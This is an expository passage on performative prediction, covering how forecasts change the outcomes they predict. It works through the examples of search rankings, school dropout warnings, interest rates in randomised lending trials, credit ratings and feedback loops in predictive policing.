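### Searching for an optimum

A firm can tell from its own data whether its model is stable, but not whether it is optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that to check optimality, the firm would have to compare its model's loss with the loss that every other model would have on the data that other model would produce if deployed.

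One solution is for the firm to release a slightly altered model, measure the loss, and keep changing the model in whichever direction lowers it. This can take many releases, and it finds the optimum reliably only if the performative risk is convex. Otherwise the firm may settle on a model that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

Suppose the coins land heads 55% of the time under a forecast of 50%, and their sensitivity is 0.75. A firm that starts with a forecast above 40% will move step by step to 100%, where the loss is 0.075. A firm that starts below 40% will move to 0%, where the loss is 0.175, and stay there because a small move back would raise its loss. The coins will then land tails more than four times out of five, despite their natural lean towards heads.

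A bandit search explores the whole range of models instead. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for each pull. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how Jagadeesan and colleagues adapted this approach to performative prediction in 2022. A gambler learns only how much one machine paid out, but a firm observes all the data that arose under its model, so it can calculate how any other model would do on the same data. If it also knows a limit on the sensitivity, it can bound how much steering could improve the result and discard some models without trying them.

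For instance, suppose the firm uses the stable model of the original coin and considers forecasting 30% for x = 1 instead. On its present data, that forecast would have a loss of about 0.40. Steering could lower this by at most 0.12, to 0.28, which is still above the firm's current loss of 0.179. The same calculation rules out every forecast below 51.7%.

Even so, the search becomes slow when a model has many parameters. Jagadeesan and colleagues evaluate the search by its regret, the total extra loss of all the models released compared with always using the optimal one. In the worst case their guarantee covers, a firm whose model has ten parameters would need about four thousand times as many releases to halve its average regret. If the model had no influence on the data, four times as many would be enough.

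The last approach is to model how people respond. The firm estimates the distribution map from past releases and then works out which model would be optimal if the estimate were right. Miller and colleagues show that this takes far less data than a general search when the model's only effect is to shift the data in proportion to its parameters. According to 2024 work that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report, even an inaccurate response model can beat a general search when data are scarce, because the general search needs so many observations. But if the response model is wrong, some error remains no matter how much data the firm collects.

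Some researchers derive people's responses from economic theory, assuming that everyone knows the model and changes their features whenever they would gain on balance. In 2021 Jagadeesan and colleagues found that this assumption leads to decision rules that place the greatest burden on people among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, measured by what people must spend to obtain a favourable decision. A firm that expects everyone to game its model demands more of them than it would if it expected some people to be honest or inattentive.

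All these approaches amount to experimenting on people. When a bank tries a model, it charges real borrowers the interest rates that the model recommends, and to learn whether higher forecasts cause defaults, it has to give some borrowers higher forecasts. Estimating a response model from old data avoids new trials only because the bank's earlier changes of model served as trials. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest, as a direction for future research, adapting methods that restrict a search to options with acceptable consequences. A firm that could already simulate people's responses could search on a computer, but it would first have to learn how people respond.

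### Performative power

Whether steering is worthwhile depends on how much influence a firm has. Two navigation services may use the same model, but the one with millions of drivers can cause a traffic jam and the one with a few hundred cannot. Hardt and colleagues call this influence performative power and define it as

P = the largest value, over all models f the firm could use, of the average over people u of dist(z(u), z_f(u)).

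Here z(u) is person u's present data, and z_f(u) is what those data would be if the firm switched to f. The function dist measures how different the two are. An investigator chooses the people, the data and the distance function to suit the question. In a study of a video platform's influence on radicalisation, for example, z(u) could be the number of minutes viewer u spends on radical videos. Performative power would be the largest average change in those minutes the platform could cause by changing its recommendations.

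Performative power limits the gain from steering. If a firm fits a model to data from any past release, and the loss changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, then

PR(fitted model) ≤ PR(optimal model) + 4LP.

The proof uses the fact that any model the firm could choose moves the data by at most P from their present state. The data under any two models are therefore at most 2P apart, so replacing one set of data with the other changes a given model's loss by at most 2LP. The proof makes this replacement once for the fitted model and once for the optimal model, to compare each model's loss after release with its loss on the old data. The fitted model does at least as well as the optimal one on the old data, so its loss after release is at most 4LP higher than the optimal model's.

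If P is zero, the firm can lower its error only by learning. Hardt and colleagues compare such a firm to a price taker, a seller too small to affect the market price. As P grows, the bound soon stops being informative. For the self-fulfilling coin at its stable model, P is about 0.19, so the bound on the gain is about 0.77, while the actual gain is 0.009. With L = 1, the bound guarantees a gain below 0.01 only if P is at most 0.0025, which means the firm can change no more than one yes-or-no outcome in 400.

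### Monopoly and competition

Hardt and colleagues then ask how performative power depends on the market. In their model, a firm accepts or rejects applicants, who can change their features at a cost to be accepted. A person will spend at most what acceptance is worth to her, minus the value of her best alternative. If acceptance is worth $100 and the alternative $60, the firm can get her to spend up to $40 on improving her application. A monopolist has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person, because it can then push each person to her limit. Under a single rule, some people qualify without effort and others give up.

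Competition can remove this power entirely. Suppose two firms offer identical services and applicants choose whichever has the easier standard. In equilibrium, both firms use the lowest standard at which they don't lose money. If one raises its standard, its applicants switch to the other firm instead of changing anything about themselves, so each firm's performative power is zero. This resembles the economic result that two sellers of identical goods are enough to bring prices down to cost. The argument requires the services to be perfect substitutes, which rival platforms rarely are.

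Hardt and colleagues also analyse a market in which people choose firms at random. Each firm's power then declines gradually as firms are added. In the coin example, suppose each coin responds to the forecast of one randomly chosen firm, while every firm is scored on all the coins. A single firm forecasts 90% when the true probability is 80%. Two firms that each anticipate their own influence both forecast 82% when the truth is 78%, and ten firms forecast 77.6% when the truth is 76.9%. As the number of firms grows, the forecast approaches the stable 76.7%, which is correct. If the firms collude, they have the same influence as a monopolist and forecast 90% again.

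Competition therefore makes the forecasts more honest here but slightly raises their prediction error, so an evaluator who looked only at error would prefer the monopolist.

### An experiment on search rankings

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in a setting where it had become a legal question. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion because Google had pushed rival price-comparison sites down its search results and displayed its own service in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Much of the case depended on how many clicks such changes can redirect.

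The researchers had no access to Google's ranking algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged results on the user's own computer. For each new search on Google or Bing, it randomly chose either the normal page or an altered one. The altered Google pages had two of the top three results swapped, advertisements or shopping boxes hidden, or both. This usually took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. The researchers recruited 85 people, personally or by email, and collected 56,971 clicks between September 2023 and January 2024. They kept 45,625 after discarding, among others, those from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected behaviour.

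On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% when it swapped places with the second result. Swapping it with the third result lowered its share by 27 percentage points. Performative power is the largest effect a firm could achieve, so the effect of any one change is a lower bound on it. Google's power over clicks on its top result is therefore at least 0.27 for these users. The effect on Bing looked larger, but only 1.1% of the clicks came from Bing.

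Advertisements and shopping boxes increased the effect. On searches where a shopping box normally appeared, moving the top result down one place and adding shopping boxes and advertisements above it reduced its clicks by 66%. This figure is less certain than the others, because only 3.2% of the recorded events came from such searches.

In every arrangement, the result in first place received the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the rankings they tested were close to stable. If Google put its second-best result first, users would click on it more than on any other, and the click data would seem to confirm the ranking. Comparing different results in the same position still showed a difference between the rankings. The usual top result received more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension put them there. Google's order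 therefore seems to reflect what users want better than the alternatives do, although position accounts for much of the top result's lead.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use these figures to estimate how much of a comparison site's traffic Google could divert. They suppose that 80% of the site's search traffic comes from Google, that 70% of that traffic arrives while the site is among the top two results, and that the effect on those visits is 80% of the measured 66%. Multiplying these figures gives about 30%. The shares are assumptions for a thought experiment, although the Commission found that Google accounted for up to 82% of traffic to comparison sites in 2012.

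The experiment measures immediate reactions by a small group of acquaintances and volunteers. If Google permanently ranked worse results first, users might learn to scroll down or switch to another search engine, and the effect would shrink. But the researchers tested only mild changes, whereas Google had often demoted rivals by several positions.

### Why records rarely identify a forecast's effect

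The search experiment could measure influence because it randomised what people saw. Banks and schools usually have only records of past forecasts and outcomes, and these often cannot show whether the forecasts had any effect.

A model gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features, so data collected under one model may not show whether its forecasts affect outcomes. Suppose a statistician sees only the data from the stable coin model. Coins with x = 1 always had a forecast of 76.7%, and 76.7% of them landed heads. This would happen if the coins started at 70% and the forecast raised their chance of heads, or if their chance was 76.7% regardless of the forecast. More flips under the same model would not distinguish the two cases. The optimal model depends on which is true, because the best forecast is 90% in the first case and 76.7% in the second.

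Data from a second model would help. If the firm had earlier forecast 70% and seen 75% heads, the rise to 76.7% would suggest that the forecast influenced the outcome. With real borrowers, though, the statistician would have to rule out a change in the economy between the two models.

In 2022, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proposed a method called predicting from predictions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise. The analyst treats the old forecast as another feature, like income or age, and trains a new model to predict the outcome from all the features. If the new model learns how the outcome varies with the forecast while the other features stay the same, the analyst can use it to estimate outcomes under forecasts that nobody has made. The method assumes that forecasts change outcomes but not features, so it does not cover applicants who change their features to game a model. It also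 requires institutions to have recorded their forecasts.

The method works only if the records contain differences in forecasts that the features do not fully explain. These differences can come from random variation, which sometimes gives two similar borrowers different forecasts. They can also come from sorting forecasts into categories. If a school marks pupils as red or yellow, a pupil just above the cut-off and another just below it are nearly identical except for the label. Without randomness or categories, the model that produced the forecasts must be more complex than the true relation between features and outcomes, so that its irregularities show up in the outcomes only if people responded to the forecasts. The analyst cannot easily verify this last condition because the true relation is unknown. If the forecast varies smoothly with the features and contains no randomness, the guarantees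 no longer hold.

Outsiders can use the same idea to study a platform without running an experiment. Two results with almost equal relevance scores may appear one above the other. Hardt and colleagues show that the effect of this difference in position gives a lower bound on performative power, as long as what one viewer sees does not affect another's choices.

Choosing an optimal model does not always require estimating the full effect of forecasts on outcomes. In 2023 Kim and Perdomo showed that when forecasts have been partly randomised, an analyst can sometimes build a simple response model that is good enough to choose the optimal model for many different losses, even if the true response is complicated. This randomisation requires the institution to deliberately treat similar people differently.

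### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Schools are a good place to apply this method because a warning that a pupil may drop out is meant to be self-negating. Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, using more than 40 features to estimate the risk for pupils in grades 6 to 9. Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin's racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023) reports that schools received a list twice a year that marked each of their pupils green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk.

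*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) is the first large-scale evaluation of the system. It draws on nearly a decade of the system's data and models, and uses the "predicting from predictions" method to test whether the forecasts had any influence. To be effective, the system has to identify pupils who are likely to drop out, and its warnings have to make them less likely to do so. Success would therefore make its forecasts look less accurate. If a pupil has a 40% risk and the school's help reduces it to 25%, the forecast of 40% will look too high in the records, whereas it would look accurate if the school ignored the warning.

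Wisconsin's records make it especially hard to tell what the warnings achieved. The department maintained that the warnings could lead to critical interventions, but it gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out. No one systematically recorded what schools did in response, so even a clear change in graduation rates would not show which kind of help had worked.

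Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also question whether schools need a forecast for each pupil. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that, because Wisconsin is highly segregated, data on whole schools or districts predict which pupils are likely to drop out as reliably as data on individual pupils. The researchers argue that inequality between places explains so much of the outcome that it weakens the case for individual forecasts, even if they are highly accurate and effective help exists. A state could instead direct money and staff to the schools with the highest risk. This would avoid putting a red mark beside a child's name, which might lower a teacher's expectations and make the forecast self-fulfilling.

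## Lending and credit ratings

In the standard loan example, a lender that forecasts a default charges a higher interest rate, which is supposed to make the default more likely. Writers often present this as settled. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) calls it "a classic self-fulfilling prophecy", and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) lists a bank's influence on its clients among effects that researchers have documented. Whether the example holds depends on how borrowers respond to interest rates, which some lenders have tested by setting rates at random.

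### The loop in a personal loan

Suppose a woman applies to borrow $5,000 for three years. The lender's model uses her income, debts and repayment history to estimate the probability that she will default. If the probability is above the lender's limit, the lender refuses her. Otherwise it offers her an interest rate high enough to cover the expected losses on people like her, and she accepts or goes elsewhere.

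The borrower would pay about $161 a month at 10% a year and about $212 at 30%. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, the extra $51 makes her miss payments. The lender then records a default and adds it to the data for its next model, which predicts a higher risk of default for similar applicants, so they are offered more expensive loans.

### Other explanations for the same records

Suppose a lender's records show that, among people with the same recorded features, 10% of borrowers with low-interest loans default, compared with 15% of those with high-interest loans. The higher rates may have caused the extra defaults, but the lender could see the same figures if they had only changed who borrowed.

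Suppose 90 applicants look identical to a lender, but 60 have a 5% risk of default and 30 have a 20% risk, whatever rate they pay. At a low rate, all 90 accept and on average nine (10%) default. At a high rate, 45 of the safer applicants find a better offer elsewhere, and the remaining 15 safe and 30 risky borrowers have an average risk of 15%. Economists call this adverse selection. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market of this kind, in which safer borrowers are the most sensitive to price. The lender's pricing has changed its data, so its model is performative in the broad sense, but the forecast has not made any borrower more likely to default.

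Refusals distort the records differently. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose forecast risk of default is above 25%, and its model forecasts 30% for a group of self-employed applicants when only 15% of them would default. The lender refuses them all, so the next training set contains no loans to them that could correct the mistake. If the model had instead forecast 10% for a group with a true risk of 30%, the lender would have made the loans, lost money and learned from the defaults. Retraining therefore tends to correct forecasts that are too low and preserve those that are too high. The lender could check for forecasts that are too high by approving a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, at the cost of some bad loans.

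A refusal can also change what happens to the applicant. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) gives the example of a business that goes bankrupt because it did not get the loan. The forecast of insolvency comes true, but the bankruptcy does not appear in the lender's repayment records. A refusal may instead spare someone a debt they could not repay. The lending model in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) represents both possibilities with a single number, the net effect of receiving a loan on the chance of default. When the lender moves its approval threshold, only applicants with scores between the old and new thresholds are affected. If 8% of applicants fall in that range and a loan changes each one's risk of default by ten percentage points, the move changes the outcome for at most 0.8% of all applicants.

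### Surprise rates in South Africa

Randomly varying the interest rates offered to borrowers does not by itself show that the rate causes default, because the offered rate also affects who takes the loan. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two effects by surprising borrowers with a new rate after they had applied.

Researchers worked with a South African company that made small loans, mostly for four months, and normally charged between 7.75% and 11.75% a month. In 2003 the company wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen rate, which could be as low as 3.25%. It approved 4,348 of those who applied. After approval, the company's software gave 41% of them a lower rate than the letter had promised. Borrowers who had accepted the same offer therefore paid different rates by chance, so a difference in their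 repayment could reflect the effect of the rate itself but not selection, meaning differences in who accepts a given offer. Comparing borrowers who had accepted different offers but ended up with the same rate isolated selection.

The contract rate had a weak effect on default. Karlan and Zinman made eight estimates using several measures of default, and seven suggested more trouble at higher rates, but only one was even marginally significant. It implied that cutting the rate by one percentage point a month would reduce the number of months in arrears by 3%. J-PAL's *Identifying Information Asymmetries in a Consumer Credit Market in South Africa*, a summary by a network of researchers who run trials on poverty, concludes that borrowers with the higher contract rate were no more likely to default. The data don't support so firm a conclusion. About 12% of the loans ended up in collection,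 and given the margin of error, the average discount of 3.5 points a month could have lowered this share by nearly four points or not at all. The selection estimates all suggested that higher offered rates attracted riskier borrowers, but none was significant.

A third randomisation had a much clearer effect. The company told 47% of borrowers that they would keep their low rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time. These borrowers defaulted 13% to 21% less than the average borrower. Karlan and Zinman call this strong evidence of moral hazard, meaning here that borrowers' efforts to repay depend on the terms they face. The result doesn't support the standard example, because the terms that mattered were those of the next loan. A pessimistic forecast might therefore increase default by ruling out good terms on future loans, even if today's rate did little harm.

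### A larger experiment in Mexico

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much larger trial. A Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 customers to annual rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% from March 2007 to May 2009. It had previously charged about 55%. The customers already had their cards, so the new rates could not affect who took one, and they did not know they were in a study.

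Among customers who paid 45% interest and had the lower of two minimum payments, 19% defaulted over the 26 months. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, preventing about one in eight defaults. The effect was statistically significant and lasted nearly three years after the bank returned everyone to its standard terms.

The mechanism resembled the one in the standard example. Customers with lower rates bought more with their cards, but their debt still fell because less interest accumulated on what they already owed. Defaults fell mainly among customers who had been using most of their credit limit.

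But at 18 months the 30-point cut in interest rates had reduced default by only about one point. Mexican central bank regulators had predicted 8.6 points on average, and respondents on a forecasting platform for social scientists had predicted 5. Losing a formal job raised the probability of default by 7.6 points over the same period, about seven times the effect of the interest rate. Castellanos and colleagues estimate that a loss of 1,000 pesos over 18 months raised default by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether it came from interest, a higher minimum payment or unemployment. On this account, interest rates had little effect because they took little cash from each customer, and they should have a bigger effect on a loan that absorbs a large part of someone's income.

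The newest customers, who had held the card for 6 to 11 months, defaulted about twice as often as those who had held it for more than two years, but cutting their interest rate had no detectable effect on their defaults. In this case, pricing by predicted risk would have set the highest rates for the customers whose defaults depended least on the rate.

### How strong the loop is

The trial in Mexico allows a rough estimate of the effect in the standard example. Each percentage point of annual interest raised the default rate by about a twelfth of a point. Suppose a bank adds one point of interest for every point of forecast default. A forecast that is ten points too high then raises the borrower's true risk by about 0.8 points, for example from 19% to about 19.8% if the bank forecast 29%.

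The hypothetical borrower described earlier, whose risk rose five points for every ten-point increase in the forecast, was six times as responsive as the Mexican borrowers. If forecasts affected risk only as strongly as they did in Mexico, retraining would quickly lead to stable forecasts, and a bank would gain very little by exaggerating them.

Other studies suggest the effect can be stronger. Economists compare such effects by elasticity, the percentage change in default for each 1% change in the interest rate. Castellanos and colleagues put their own figure at 0.20 and the South African one at 0.27. They give 1.8 for a later study by Karlan and Zinman of microfinance borrowers, and 2.2 for a 2009 study by Adams, Einav and Levin of subprime car loans. At the Mexican card's interest and default rates, an elasticity of 2.2 would mean that each percentage point of interest added about 0.9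 percentage points of default. Under the pricing assumed above, that is close to the sensitivity of 1 at which retraining may fail to settle. The loans and borrowers differed a great deal, so a particular bank cannot tell from this range which figure to expect.

The standard example is therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the way it is usually told suggests a strong effect in ordinary consumer lending, and the two randomised trials found a weak one. Neither trial followed a scoring model through the whole loop, from forecast to price to default to retraining. The lending examples in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* follow a lender's influence on its later data, but they use invented borrowers.

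### What a default does to the next score

A default also affects the borrower's later forecasts, whatever caused it. In 2018 Liu, Dean and colleagues built this into a model in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A borrower who repays gains points on her credit score and one who defaults loses points. In their simulation with American credit scores, repayment added 75 points and default took away 150. If a person repays with probability q, a loan changes her score on average by

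75q − 150(1 − q).

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive only if q, her probability of repaying, is above two thirds. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying lowers her score by 15 points on average, even though she wanted the loan and will probably repay it.

Suppose a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. It will lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, so its loans raise borrowers' scores on average. It will also turn away people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, whose scores would have risen on average if they had received loans.

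Liu and colleagues used the model to examine rules meant to make lending fairer between groups. One rule requires equal approval rates, and another equal approval rates among people who would repay. Either can help a disadvantaged group by extending loans to people the bank wrongly rejects. But if a rule pushes lending far enough below the two-thirds mark, the group's average score falls and its members are worse off when they next apply. The result depends on how scores are distributed in each group, so a rule that helps in one market may do harm in another.

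From the Mexican trial, Castellanos and colleagues estimate that defaulting on the card reduced a borrower's probability of having a new formal loan a year later by 65 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Borrowers who lost access to banks were left with informal lenders, whose average rate in a Mexican household survey was 291% a year. Job loss accounted for roughly 14% of defaults on the card, so a credit record partly measures bad luck. A lender that treats a default as a sign of a lasting trait will charge the borrower more or refuse her long after she has found another job. The trial did not establish whether this then causes further defaults.

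### Company ratings

Credit rating agencies forecast whether companies and governments will repay their debts and publish the forecasts as grades. Investors act on the grades, and some loan contracts raise the borrower's interest rate automatically after a downgrade. Gustavo Manso analysed this feedback in *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (2013).

Gustavo Manso's "Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings" (2013) models a company whose interest payments depend on its rating and whose shareholders stop paying once keeping the company alive costs them more than it is worth. The agency tries to rate accurately. A lower rating raises the interest bill, so shareholders stop paying sooner, and the higher chance of default justifies the lower rating. The same company can therefore have two equilibria in which the agency's ratings are accurate, a "soft" one with good ratings, low interest and late default,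 and a "tough" one with poor ratings, high interest and early default.

This situation has the same structure as the example of the firm that has to renew its loans every year, for which forecasts of 10%, 45% and 80% were all correct. In Manso's model, a small piece of bad news can also cause a collapse. Suppose weak sales raise that firm's risk by 19 points, whatever the published forecast. A forecast of 29% is still correct, because lenders keep renewing at any forecast up to 30%. If the risk rises by another two points, a forecast of 31% makes some lenders withdraw, which raises the risk further, and the only correct forecast is that the firm will fail. An agency that rated the firm accurately throughout would have to downgrade it drastically after a minor setback.

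Manso concludes that agencies should consider how their ratings affect a company's survival as well as whether the ratings are accurate. He also finds that more competition between agencies can increase downgrades and defaults.

### Do downgrades cause distress?

Agencies usually downgrade companies that are already in trouble, so the later defaults of many of these companies are weak evidence that downgrades cause defaults. To isolate the effect of ratings, researchers have looked for rating changes unrelated to the company's own condition.

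Kisgen and Strahan studied a 2003 decision by the US Securities and Exchange Commission to let investors use ratings from a Canadian agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service, for regulatory purposes. The agency had already published its ratings, so investors learned nothing new about the companies. Yet borrowing costs fell for companies that it rated more favourably than other agencies did, by about 0.39 percentage points for each grade of difference.

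Credit rating agencies rarely rate a company above its own government, a practice known as the "sovereign ceiling". When an agency downgrades a government, companies at the ceiling tend to be downgraded too, while similar companies with slightly lower ratings are not. In *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (2017), Almeida, Cunha and colleagues found that companies at the ceiling then faced higher borrowing costs, borrowed less and cut investment by more than the others. This is good evidence that ratings affect companies, but it does not show that downgrades cause defaults.

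A downgrade can lead to failure most directly when a company's contracts require it to hand over cash if its rating falls. The American insurer AIG had many such contracts in 2008. When the main agencies downgraded it on 15 September, its trading partners could demand more collateral than it could pay, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. AIG had already suffered heavy losses on mortgage securities, so the downgrade hastened the crisis but was not its only cause.

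The evidence on governments is harder to interpret. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz argued in 1999 that rating agencies had failed to foresee the East Asian financial crisis and then downgraded the affected countries by more than their economies justified, which made foreign borrowing more expensive and deepened the crisis. They judged the downgrades excessive by comparing actual ratings with those a statistical model predicted from economic conditions. But an agency might have known something the model left out, such as how close a government was to running out of foreign currency. In that case, the harsher rating would have been a better forecast of trouble that was already coming.

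## Predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to forecast where crime will happen next. Police learn little about the streets they do not patrol, just as a lender learns nothing about how the applicants it refuses would have repaid. If officers patrol where the forecast is highest and record the offences they see there, the software then learns from records that its own forecast helped to produce.

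The best-known program, PredPol, divides a city into boxes 500 feet on a side. Each box has a baseline rate of crime, and each recent crime in the box temporarily raises its forecast. PredPol's founders took this idea from models of earthquake aftershocks. At the start of a shift, officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts.

### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) isolated the loop in a model with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both A's share of recorded crime and the chance that he patrols A.

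Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime the officer finds makes the count 2 to 1, so he now goes to that district two days out of three. If he finds the next crime there too, the count is 3 to 1 and he goes there three days out of four. He finds less crime in the other district only because he visits it less, so he never discovers that the two are alike. In the long run, each district's share of the balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. In half of such cities, one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols.

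A longer history makes the final split vary less but preserves any existing imbalance. If the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, A will on average have 600 of the first 1,000 recorded crimes. The gap in the record grows from 2 crimes to 200, although the districts are identical.

If one district has even slightly more crime, Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually receives all the patrols. Their example is a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. They take the proper goal to be patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52%. "Eventually" can be a very long time, however. On a typical path, each time A's record grows tenfold, B's grows by a factor of 10 to the power 1.1, or about 12.6. Starting from ten balls of each colour and leaving luck aside, the urn develops like this:

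| Patrols so far | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Gap | Patrols going to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 126 | 26 | 56% |
| 24,000 | 1,000 | 1,585 | 585 | 61% |
| 280,000 | 10,000 | 19,953 | 9,953 | 67% |

One officer patrolling once a day would need about 66 years to reach the third row. Patrols become skewed much faster when the chances differ more. If the chances are 10% and 20%, B should get two thirds of the patrols, but after about 6,000 patrols it gets 91%.

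### Correcting the record

The correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers find, each with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime, and A receives 900 of 1,000 patrols. On average, officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The force then discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves nine from each.

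Survey statisticians instead divide each count by the chance of observing it, which gives the same result without discarding any data. A's 90 crimes divided by 0.9 and B's 10 divided by 0.1 both come to 100. Both methods require knowing how likely a patrol was in each district on each day and whether an officer found each crime or a resident reported it, but not how the forecasting software works. B must still receive some patrols, because no weighting can recover crimes from a district that officers never visit.

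Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's published algorithm, using simulated drug crime in two Oakland districts. Without the filter, the share of patrols sent to each district varied widely from run to run. Adding it made the share fluctuate around the correct value, though still with considerable noise.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the record regardless of where officers patrol. If residents of the districts with chances of 10% and 20% report crime at the same rates at which officers find it, and the two sources have equal weight, the urn settles with 73% of patrols going to B. The correct share is 67%, and officers' discoveries alone would lead to 100%. The force can correct the remaining error by applying the filter only to discovered crimes and counting reported ones in full.

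For many kinds of crime, officers discover only a small part of what they record. According to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes known to the police, and officers on the scene about 6%. With discoveries and reports in that ratio, B would receive 68% of the patrols in the urn model, almost exactly the right share. The loop matters most for offences with no victim to call the police, such as drug possession. This result also assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if reporting rates differ.

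### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, had produced the Oakland data to study this kind of offence. To measure drug crime independently of the police, they created a synthetic population of simulated residents who match the city's demographic make-up. They then used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to estimate how many of these residents used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas with about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

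Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police's drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of Oakland. Black residents would have been in flagged areas at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. The disparity was already in the police records, and the algorithm reproduced it without needing a feedback loop.

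To study feedback, the simulation in *To predict and serve?* raised the number of crimes observed in each flagged area by 20% and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The forecasts for flagged areas rose increasingly above those for the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime but does not measure how much they find.

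Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live, so a map of users' homes is a poor map of drug crime. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs. This only partly answers the objection, since a nightclub may be far from a user's home. But a difference of 200 to 1 is too large for drug use away from home to explain much of it.

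### The reply, and a trial in Los Angeles

A stronger objection from PredPol's defenders was that the company did not forecast drug crime. According to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. In Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company's Brian MacDonald gave the reason that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. In effect, the company agreed with Lum and Isaac about drug data but denied that their result applied to its product.

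*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) tested PredPol's own product. Brantingham and Mohler were among the company's founders. The data came from a randomised trial targeting burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm or a human crime analyst, chosen at random, drew the map, and the officers did not know which.

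The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and days when the analysts did. Total arrests in each division were about the same or slightly lower on the algorithm's days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes when the algorithm chose them, but also roughly twice as much crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions, and in the third they were 8.5% under the algorithm and 14.9% under the analysts.

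The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested. It cannot show that the arrests were fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, because the analysts' maps may have had the same bias. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, so both added to the same crime record. A feedback loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day alike, so comparing them would not reveal it.

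### When victims report unequally

Using victim reports instead of arrest data reduces the feedback from patrols, but victims do not report all crimes. In the United States, police heard of 63% of robberies but only 25% of rapes and sexual assaults in 2018, according to figures that Akpinar and colleagues cite. Reporting also varies by place. In a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, the share of victims who had gone to the police ranged from 13% in one district to 33% in others.

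Akpinar and colleagues used the Bogotá survey to simulate six years of crime in the city, and deleted crimes at random until each district's reporting rate matched the survey. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and had it pick the 50 one-kilometre squares it rated most dangerous each day. Usaquén had the city's highest victimization rate, 18%, and its lowest reporting rate, but the model picked only a fifth as many squares there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it picked about a quarter too many. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model flagged it.

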